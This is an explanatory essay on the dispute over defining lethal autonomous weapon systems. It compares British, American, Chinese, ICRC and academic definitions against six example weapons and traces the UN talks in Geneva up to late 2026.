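# What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system: the dispute over the definition

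## What an autonomous weapon does, and why the line is hard to draw

Broadly, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. States at the United Nations talks in Geneva call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Most definitions include these features, but states have argued since 2013 about where the category begins and ends. The definition matters because a treaty limits only the weapons it covers. A wide definition would cover guns that navies have relied on since 1980, while a narrow one could exclude every weapon now in service.

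Suppose an operator tells a drone to attack any tank it finds inside a box on the map, and an hour later it finds one and attacks. The operator chose the type of target and the area, but did not choose this tank and may never learn that it was there, so it is unclear who selected the target. The law professor Aurel Sari sets out two answers (Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Selecting may cover both the operator's choice of a category and the drone's discovery of an instance, in which case a person did part of the selecting. It may also cover only the discovery, in which case the machine did all of it, but only because this reading leaves out what the operator contributed. Both readings fit ordinary English, and nearly all definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the word "select", so they share this ambiguity.

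### The steps of an attack

An attack is a series of tasks, four of which matter to the definition. Finding means detecting an object. Identifying means working out what it is, which a weapon usually does by comparing its sensor readings with a target profile, a general description such as a heat shape or a radar signal. Selecting means choosing that object to strike, and engaging is the military term for attacking it. Diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging the critical functions, to distinguish them from tasks such as navigation, where autonomy worries few people.

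A machine can do any one of these tasks while people do the rest. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks, gives the example of a radar that works out where incoming shells came from, while a person decides whether to fire back. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes air combat beyond visual range, where the computer also identifies the target. The pilot sees only what the computer reports about the other aircraft but still chooses to target it, and the missile homes in on it. An active protection system, which shoots down rockets on their way to a vehicle, also selects the targets, since the crew switch it on before any rocket is in the air.

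Selection also happens in stages, as Sari shows using NATO's procedure for planned strikes. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts propose candidates, reviewers check that each is lawful to attack, commanders rank those that pass, and the crew that fires must confirm that it has found the listed target. Software already helps at many of these stages. A weapon in the field has far less computing power and intelligence to draw on than a headquarters, so Sari expects it to take over only the last stage, scanning an area and matching what it finds against a profile that people wrote. If that is right, people do some of the selecting for every autonomous weapon, and anyone writing a definition has to decide how close to the strike that human selection must come.

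### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe this division of labour by saying whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz give the standard meanings. With a human in the loop, the machine does its task for a time, then stops and waits for a person before going on. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

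The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a human's role in a task, but a weapon performs many tasks, so they don't mark a single line. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch to a target that a person chose. It does not wait for anyone, and no one can call it back, so by the general meaning the human is out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz nevertheless class it as "in the loop" because a person decided what to hit, which they consider the decision that counts. They may well be right, but then the classification depends only on who chose the target, and the loop adds nothing to it.

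Labels such as "autonomous" also describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself, because the same weapon can change category when its operator switches modes. Sailors normally control the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, directly, but the operator can put it into an automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025), a brochure for a small Israeli munition, advertises both automatic search and attack and a "Man in the Loop" feature to avoid collateral damage.

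Analysts also disagree about how much a person on the loop can do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that at machine speed supervision becomes rubber-stamping, because people defer to the machine and have no time to check it. Scharre and Horowitz are much less worried about existing weapons, but they concede that the crew of a defensive system may be unable to prevent a first wrong shot and able only to stop later ones.

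Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on these weapons, suggests replacing the loop vocabulary with talk of human judgment over the use of force. Officials confuse the loop of a commander who authorizes a mission with that of an operator who watches a screen. Horowitz's wording is clearer about responsibility, but it does not help much to distinguish autonomous weapons from others, because some commander's judgment precedes the launch of nearly any weapon.

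### Six test weapons

Six cases will serve to test each definition from here on.

An anti-vehicle mine is the simplest case. The treaty definition of a mine, which Sari quotes, covers a munition under, on or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off by presence, proximity or contact. The trigger can be a simple mechanical switch. The United States gives the example of a commander who fears a tank attack and mines a mountain pass. The soldiers know exactly where the mines are but nothing about the particular tank. Sari doubts that a mine selects anything, since it reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing possible targets.

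The Phalanx has defended American ships against missiles and aircraft at close range since 1980. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System* (2024) describes a 20 mm cannon system that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets, then check the result, with no human help. In automatic control, it ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers the distance between those points in about 18 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to approve each engagement. In ChinaTalk's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

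The American HARM is an example of a fire-and-forget missile. It homes in on radar transmitters. Scharre and Horowitz put its maximum range at 90 kilometres and its top speed at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The crew must fire it at a radar they already know about. If no target is in front of the seeker when it switches on, the missile cannot search for one and will probably run out of fuel.

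The Harpy also attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area until it finds or receives a target, then destroys itself in the strike. *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". IAI states that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. It flies a search pattern, compares each radar signal it picks up with a library of hostile ones, and dives on a match without asking an operator for approval. Scharre and Horowitz use a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives at least 2.7 hours aloft. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's page, advertises missions of up to nine hours.

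Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that a loitering munition such as the Harpy needs no more sophisticated a sensor or software than a homing missile such as the HARM. The difference lies in the time and area available for the search, and by their figures the Harpy flies for about 36 times as long. They treat this as a difference in kind, because a short flight means the person firing must know the target. This separates the two weapons but does not settle how to classify a missile that could search for twenty minutes. Sari notes that a homing missile begins to move into the Harpy's category once its users widen the search enough for it to accept any member of a class of targets.

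The next example is a small attack drone that steers itself through the last seconds of flight after its operator marks a target on a video screen, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Russia's Lancet is similar. Heller (2023) describes it as circling an area that its users set in advance and then engaging a preselected target without human intervention, and counts it as an autonomous weapon. Under Scharre and Horowitz's test, the Lancet would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

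The remaining case is software that lists targets for human approval but applies no force itself. The American Project Maven uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, does not count such software as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. Sari draws the same boundary but warns that automation can reduce the human's part to confirming what the software proposes, even with a person formally in the loop.

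In the table, "target" means the particular object that the weapon strikes, as opposed to the class it belongs to.

| Weapon | Who or what fixes the target | The time | The place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | The vehicle that sets it off | That vehicle's arrival | The soldiers who lay the mine |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The system, among incoming objects that meet its criteria | The threat's approach, once the operator has switched the mode on | The ship's position and the gun's range |
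| HARM missile | The crew | The crew, to within minutes | The crew, who fire at a known radar |
| Harpy | The munition, when a signal matches its library | The moment it finds a match, possibly hours after launch | The operator sets the area; the radar's position fixes the point |
| Drone with self-guidance at the end | The operator, who marks it | The operator, to within seconds | The operator, apart from any last movement of the target |
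| Target-listing software | The software proposes, a person approves | The people who order the strike | The same people, often relying on the software's data |

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs attacks with all of these. Under its duty of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians. The United States and the ICRC agree that these duties bind people, who cannot transfer them to a machine.

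The ICRC and the United States disagree about how much is new when a weapon's user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of a strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user must then judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and can do so only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. The United States sees less that is new. In the US view, a commander who lawfully lays anti-tank mines has no specific tank in mind either, and similar reasoning can cover a weapon that reliably hits only military objectives and puts few civilians at risk. Sari objects to the ICRC's timing, arguing that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object.

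In the example of the drone searching a box for tanks, the hour between launch and strike matters because circumstances can change. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one when the drone arrives. But by then its crew may have surrendered, or refugees may be walking beside it. If the operator had told the drone to look for lorries carrying ammunition, even their status as military objectives would be uncertain, because a lorry becomes one only through its purpose or use.

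### How the subject reached Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework treaty with a protocol for each kind of weapon, among them mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one firm objection stops a text. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses LAWS, drafts a report after each session, which the states also adopt by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states called on the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The GGE agreed on a working description of LAWS in September 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that two months later the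 parties still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

Human rights advocates had pressed the subject before the CCW took it up. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against "killer robots", in November 2012, and in April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on the same weapons to the Human Rights Council. Later in 2013 the CCW's parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created the GGE, which first met in November 2017. The 2013 mandate named the weapons but did not define them. Britain and the United States had already written their own definitions, which differed.

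## The first national definitions, and how each was revised

Britain published its definition in March 2011, the United States in November 2012 and China in April 2018. Britain and the United States wrote for their own armed forces, while China wrote for the Geneva talks. Of the three original definitions, only the American one covers any of the six test weapons.

### United Kingdom: a machine that understands intent

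The British definition comes from *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence discussion document about drones. The ministry wanted to distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous", which companies were using interchangeably. Under its definitions, an automated system follows preset rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It works out how to achieve what its commanders want and chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still monitor it.

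The ministry added that such systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. It classed a system that only follows rules as automated, however complex the rules. It concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous.

None of the six test weapons comes close to meeting the British definition either. The Harpy matches radar signals, the kind of rule-following that the ministry called automated. The ministry would not even have called it an unmanned aircraft, because that category excluded anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not meant to return. The Phalanx ranks threats by fixed criteria. The HARM and the self-guiding drone pursue a target that a person chose, the mine has only a trigger, and the target-listing software applies no force. Even a drone sent to attack any tank inside a set area would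 not qualify, although nobody chose the tank. The definition depends on what the machine understands, so it makes no difference who picked the target or how long the weapon searched.

Some weapons also fit neither of the two British categories well. A drone that recognizes tanks with software trained on images, for example, does not follow rules that anyone wrote, and its makers cannot always predict its output, but it has nothing close to a human understanding of the battle.

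The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) replaced the 2011 document and kept the definition almost word for word. By then British policy relied on it. The ministry wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that nobody was likely to have them for many years, if at all. This was true under the ministry's definition, but it revealed very little about the weapons Britain did have. The same publication lists the Phalanx as an existing automated system, while the Pentagon would call it autonomous. The ministry also thought commanders and politicians highly unlikely to want a fully autonomous weapon, so the government was renouncing something it did not expect to want.

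Other British weapons were still subject to some controls. Military lawyers review every new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. The ministry also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. But it considered a weapon in an automatic mode to be under human control if a person had set its parameters. A Harpy's operator also does this by choosing where it searches. For long missions in complex settings, the ministry also expected some continuing supervision and a two-way data link.

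### The Lords' objections and the British reply

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called Britain's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and gave the government eight months to change it. In its commentary *Lords AI committee*, the disarmament group Article 36 welcomed the demand and argued that Britain had treated autonomous weapons as science fiction, far from the systems that other states wanted to discuss. Army Technology, a trade publication, quotes the committee's warning that without an agreed definition Britain could stumble "through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

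The government replied in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, that there was nothing yet to align with because the GGE had not reached consensus on a definition. This was accurate but did not answer the committee, which had asked for wording "the same, or similar" to what others used. Britain could have adopted such wording without waiting for a common text. And because the GGE works by consensus, a British definition so far from the others made a common text harder to reach. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained that the government was keeping its own position while it waited for the experts, who he thought had already had ample time.

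The ministry later withdrew the 2017 publication, and the web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* directs readers to a general document on air power instead. By 2023, when a second Lords committee examined AI in weapons, the ministry was relying on a different rule. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of that inquiry, AI weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This drops the requirement for machine understanding. A Harpy with AI in its target recognition would clearly come under the rule, and the argument would be about whether its operator was involved enough, which the rule gives no way to measure.

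Opinion on the new approach was mixed. One witness, in evidence to the 2023 inquiry published by UK Parliament, called Britain "a bit of an international outlier" on defining the term but thought that the phrase about human involvement might gain support elsewhere. Peers debated the committee's report in April 2024. Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reports that they disagreed over the government's reluctance to adopt a working definition, with some asking for much more caution and others for less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records the government's reply, in which the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, agreed with the committee's general advice to proceed with caution.

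In 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether regulation of autonomous weapons was adequate. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, answered that Britain would always comply with IHL, according to UK Parliament's *Autonomous weapons systems*. Britain has replaced a definition that covered nothing with a standard for human involvement, and it now has no settled definition of the weapons.

### United States: who selected the target

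The American definition depends on whether a human or the machine selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition does not require the machine to understand anything, and it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

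The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and kept this definition except for the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the deletion changed nothing of substance, because the directive still defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026) still quotes the 2023 wording as the American definition.

The second category, semi-autonomous weapons, covers those "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide itself in the final approach to the target, but the operator must still decide which targets to engage.

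The two definitions overlap because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its users intend. Once a homing missile's seeker switches on, the missile attacks any matching target it detects, so in a sense it can select. But the Pentagon counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if their users follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets they chose. A HARM fired at a known radar meets this condition. The classification of a missile that could search for twenty minutes would depend on whether its crew could still expect the seeker to find only their chosen target. The directive does not specify how high the probability must be, and it sets no maximum flight time or search area for the category.

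The most important change in 2023 was a definition of "specific target group", a term that the 2012 directive had used without explaining. It now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. Without this limit, a commander could have called "all enemy tanks" a group and described a weapon that hunted them as semi-autonomous. The limit also settles, for American purposes, the ambiguity that Sari finds in "select". An operator who chooses only a category has not selected a target, so the drone searching the box for tanks is autonomous.

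This is essentially Scharre and Horowitz's test. The two are related because Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre, *NOTEWORTHY*, 2023, introduction).

Applied to the six weapons, the 2023 wording gives these results:

| Weapon | American category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | The Pentagon excludes mines by name |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, with operator supervision | The system chooses among incoming objects, and the crew can intervene |
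| HARM missile | Semi-autonomous | The crew choose the radar and fire so that the seeker should find only that one |
| Harpy | Autonomous | The operator chooses an area and types of radar, which do not count as a specific target group |
| Drone with self-guidance at the end | Semi-autonomous | The drone homes in on a target that the operator marked |
| Target-listing software | Outside the directive on its own | The software is not a weapon system |

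Because the Pentagon excludes mines, it does not have to decide whether a mine selects targets. The other classifications follow from the definitions, which put the HARM and the Harpy in different categories. The British definition could not distinguish the two.

### A review procedure, with no ban

The American categories determine who must approve a weapon, not whether the armed forces may have it. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will stay within the time and area those commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from an operator.

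Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some autonomous ones, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Phalanx is therefore exempt even though it counts as autonomous, while a Harpy in American service would need the review.

The 2012 exemption for defensive systems did not extend to selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 exemption covers only systems that target equipment. A weapon that picked out people on its own would therefore go to senior review, but the directive does not prohibit it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

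The revision also widened the exemptions. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles no longer need senior review if they target only equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also asked the United States to adopt prohibitions in national law and work for a treaty.

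Because the definition triggers paperwork rather than a ban, the Pentagon could make it fairly broad. A treaty would attach heavier consequences to the same words, and American diplomats were more cautious in Geneva. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the first GGE session, explained the Pentagon's terms but recommended that states identify characteristics of LAWS rather than negotiate a definition.

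### China: five characteristics at once

China did propose characteristics, in a working paper of April 2018. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an essay that quotes the paper, calls them essential features. There are five:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
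- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, or targets".
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Many weapons have one or two of these features. A weapon with all five would be useless to an army, because it would attack its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's, nobody could call it off, and its behaviour would change in ways its makers had not foreseen. International humanitarian law already forbids the use of such a weapon, because it strikes regardless of target and its users could not meet their duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

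None of the six test weapons qualifies. The Harpy and the HARM hit only what matches their programming, the Phalanx has an operator who can stop it, and a person chooses the self-guiding drone's target. The software has no payload. The simplest of the six, an anti-vehicle mine with a mechanical trigger, comes closest. It is lethal, works without anyone's control once soldiers have laid it, may have no off switch, and explodes under any vehicle that sets it off, but it does not learn.

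China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the list again, this time to describe only "unacceptable" systems. It suggested that states prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics", on the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The 2022 list is open-ended, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on it, adding a sixth can only narrow the category.

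The second category in the 2022 paper is "acceptable" systems. These may be highly autonomous, but they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with IHL. China would leave each country to decide how to regulate them. The two categories leave a gap. Nobody can call back a HARM in flight, so it is not acceptable on a literal reading, but it is not unacceptable either, because it does not strike regardless of target. A loitering munition that its operator could not recall would fall into the same gap, and states disagree most about weapons of this sort.

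Some observers think China kept its position ambiguous so that it could favour a ban in public and develop the weapons anyway. On 13 April 2018, days after the first paper appeared, Chinese diplomats in Geneva called for a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that they meant use only. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the Chinese air force gave details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The version in Lawfare adds that China had supported a binding protocol in a 2016 paper but left that support out of the 2018 one.

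The other reading is that China wants a real but narrow ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a treaty, took the diplomats' statement as support for a ban and added China to its list of countries in favour, which then stood at 26. China explained its position in the 2022 paper by arguing that a weapon with autonomy at some steps of an attack need not be indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their peaceful use of the technology.

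A government with either motive could have written these papers, but China probably made the definition narrow on purpose, since it kept all five characteristics after four years of discussion. Either way, the proposed ban would have restricted China very little, because it would not have covered the Harpy or any of the other five test weapons. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's parties that November, supported further GGE talks and did not repeat the list.

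## The functional approach, and whether the definition decides if limits are possible

The ICRC takes a functional approach, defining autonomous weapons by the tasks they perform without human intervention, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. This definition covers far more weapons than the original British and Chinese definitions did.

### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to the first Geneva meeting of experts, described weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later the ICRC explained that these functions matter most to targeting decisions, and so to compliance with IHL.

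The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) defined an autonomous weapon more fully, as any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralizing, damaging or destroying it. Unlike Britain, the ICRC did not separate "highly automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, because many experts saw no clear technical difference and the legal questions were the same.

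The ICRC knew that this definition included weapons already in service and considered that an advantage, because states could study those weapons to learn what made some of them acceptable. Missile defences, for example, did a single job, fired mainly at objects, worked within a limited area and time, and had operators who could switch them off. The ICRC later proposed rules based on these limits.

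The ICRC's position (2021) added an account of how the strike begins. Someone activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the strike when an object or person matches a generalized target profile. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time and place.

The new wording clearly covers the anti-vehicle mine. Sari doubts that a mine selects anything, but a vehicle certainly triggers it. In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC lists weight among the things a sensor may measure, so even a pressure switch counts as a sensor, and it names mines as autonomous weapons already in use. The Phalanx in automatic mode also qualifies, and Defense One (2021) gave it as an existing example when reporting the ICRC president's speech on the new position. The Harpy qualifies too, because its operator does not know which radar will set it off.

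The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to targets defined in advance, so the drone that homes in on a marked target falls outside the definition. Software that lists targets also falls outside it.

The HARM is a harder case because its classification depends on what the crew know when they fire it. If they fire it at a known radar, they have chosen the target, so it is not autonomous. But the ICRC's 2021 list of autonomous weapons includes certain missiles, and its 2016 paper describes missiles that crews fire into an area, where onboard sensors select the object to strike. A crew who fired a HARM towards a place where they only expected a radar to be operating would arguably be using an autonomous weapon.

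When the HARM is used normally, the ICRC and the Pentagon disagree about only one of the six weapons, the mine, which the Pentagon excludes by name.

### Twelve official definitions compared

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 official definitions from states and from bodies such as the ICRC and NATO. It focuses on four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and purpose of use.

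National definitions differed widely. In 2016 France limited the term to weapons with no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command, and said that such weapons "do not currently exist". Germany's definition covered systems that exclude people completely from decisions about their use. The Dutch definition covered weapons that select and engage targets matching set criteria, but only if nobody could stop the attack after launch. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that work within tight limits of space and time. The Phalanx has a crew who can intervene, so it does not meet the French or Dutch definition, and it probably falls within Norway's exception.

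Taddeo and Blanchard argue that definitions built on futuristic machines draw attention away from existing weapons and make promises of a ban meaningless. They also object to treating autonomy as the absence of control, because a weapon can find and strike a target independently while people still control where, when and whether to use it. Their other main complaint is that only the French and Chinese texts mention learning, even though learning makes a weapon harder to predict and to review for lawfulness.

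They add that none of the definitions specifies which steps people hand over to the machine. This is a little unfair to the ICRC, whose 2016 wording lists several. The criticism applies better to the American definition, which does not make clear whether "select" includes detecting the target, as the scholar Heather Roff had pointed out.

Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition starts from computer science. It defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the weights in a neural network. People deploy the agent to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent intervening. It may also be able to change the rules by which it moves between states,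 which is a form of learning, but the definition doesn't require this. Taddeo and Blanchard treat human control as a way of using the weapon, not as part of its definition.

| Weapon | ICRC, 2021 | Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Autonomous | Not autonomous: it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| HARM fired at a known radar | Not autonomous | Autonomous on a literal reading, because it attacks without further help |
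| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone with self-guidance at the end | Not autonomous | Autonomous on a literal reading, for the same reason as the HARM |
| Target-listing software | Not covered | Probably not covered, because it applies no force itself |

The literal readings depend on the word "or". If a weapon needs to perform only one of the three tasks on its own, most homing missiles qualify. Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral because no policy aim shaped it. That may be true of how they arrived at it, but a treaty that adopted it would leave out mines and could cover much of the world's missile stock.

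### The argument that no definition will work

Disagreement on this scale supports a pessimistic argument about the prospects for a treaty:

1. A narrow definition bans only weapons that nobody has.
2. A broad definition, if everything inside it is banned, covers weapons that armies rely on, so they refuse.
3. The CCW works by consensus, so one refusal is enough.
4. A line drawn at human involvement may rest on software or procedure, which an inspector cannot see.

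The point about narrow definitions fits the British, Chinese and French texts well. In *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) suspected that many delegations wanted definitions so futuristic that they would never affect a weapon their own governments might consider.

But a ban on weapons that nobody has can still be useful. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC counts that protocol among the most successful disarmament agreements, along with the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against certain exploding bullets, because full compliance is easier when no one has fielded the weapon. Armies could have built blinding lasers and might have wanted them, whereas no army would want the weapon that China described. A better test of a narrow ban is therefore whether anyone would build the weapon without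 it. A ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would meet that test. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no such weapons in use except landmines, but companies were already offering sentry guns that could fire at people without an operator's approval.

Broad definitions do cover weapons that armies rely on, and Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed some. But armies sometimes give up weapons they have. In 1997 an overwhelming majority of states decided that restrictions on anti-personnel landmines were not enough and banned them. The ban did not bind every state, and the ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to renounce these mines before their potential adversaries do. The larger problem with the argument is the assumption that a treaty must ban whatever it defines. Few advocates of a treaty want that, and the ICRC (2026) states that its aim "is not to ban all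 autonomous weapons".

The need for consensus is an obstacle within the CCW. The Group of Governmental Experts (2022) recorded proposals that ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, and endorsed none of them. The disarmament group Article 36 (2024) expected the consensus requirement to weaken the draft then under discussion and prevent agreement on a treaty. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the CCW's 128 parties.

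States can avoid the rule by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the landmine treaty, but then the countries that object usually stay out. Some refusals also have little to do with the definition. In September 2026, Türkiye told the GGE that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one, according to a UN transcript. A better definition would not meet that objection.

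### Separating scope from prohibition

The main reply to the pessimistic argument is that states can describe autonomous weapons broadly, then decide separately which to prohibit and regulate the rest. This two-tier approach removes much of the reason to fight over the definition. A navy can accept that the Phalanx is autonomous if the label brings only limits that the navy already observes.

The ICRC's 2021 position combined two prohibitions with a set of limits on everything else. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* regarded this structure itself as a significant development. In 2022, several groups of states brought proposals to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden jointly proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command,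 and regulating other weapons with autonomous features. Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol. Six others, including the United States and Britain, proposed principles and good practices. The GGE's list of options included one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL".

France and Germany had earlier defined lethal autonomous weapon systems by the absence of human control. In the joint paper, this criterion applied only to the weapons to be outlawed, so both countries could keep their narrow description while accepting rules for a wider group of weapons.

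The GGE moved more slowly. At the first informal meeting in 2014, many speakers thought it was too early for a definition. In 2018 the group reported that a purely technical threshold would be difficult to set, because autonomy is a spectrum and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. Its 2019 report, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, came close to the ICRC's approach. The group agreed that the role of autonomous functions in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the essential characteristics of these weapons. It did not decide whether a weapon needed autonomy in all three or only one. It listed other possible characteristics, such as self-adaptation and predictability, without choosing between them.

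The 2023 report moved towards two tiers, with some systems prohibited and others restricted. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group concluded that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. For other systems, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train the operators. The prohibition added little, because using a system that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful. The report still contained no definition. The CCW's parties then asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's quotation of the mandate. This left open whether the instrument would be binding.

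The two-tier approach leaves states to argue about which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people. The European group would prohibit weapons outside human control, and China's 2022 paper would prohibit only those with all five of the characteristics it lists. These governments and the ICRC could agree on a single broad definition and still disagree about what to ban.

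### What an inspector could check

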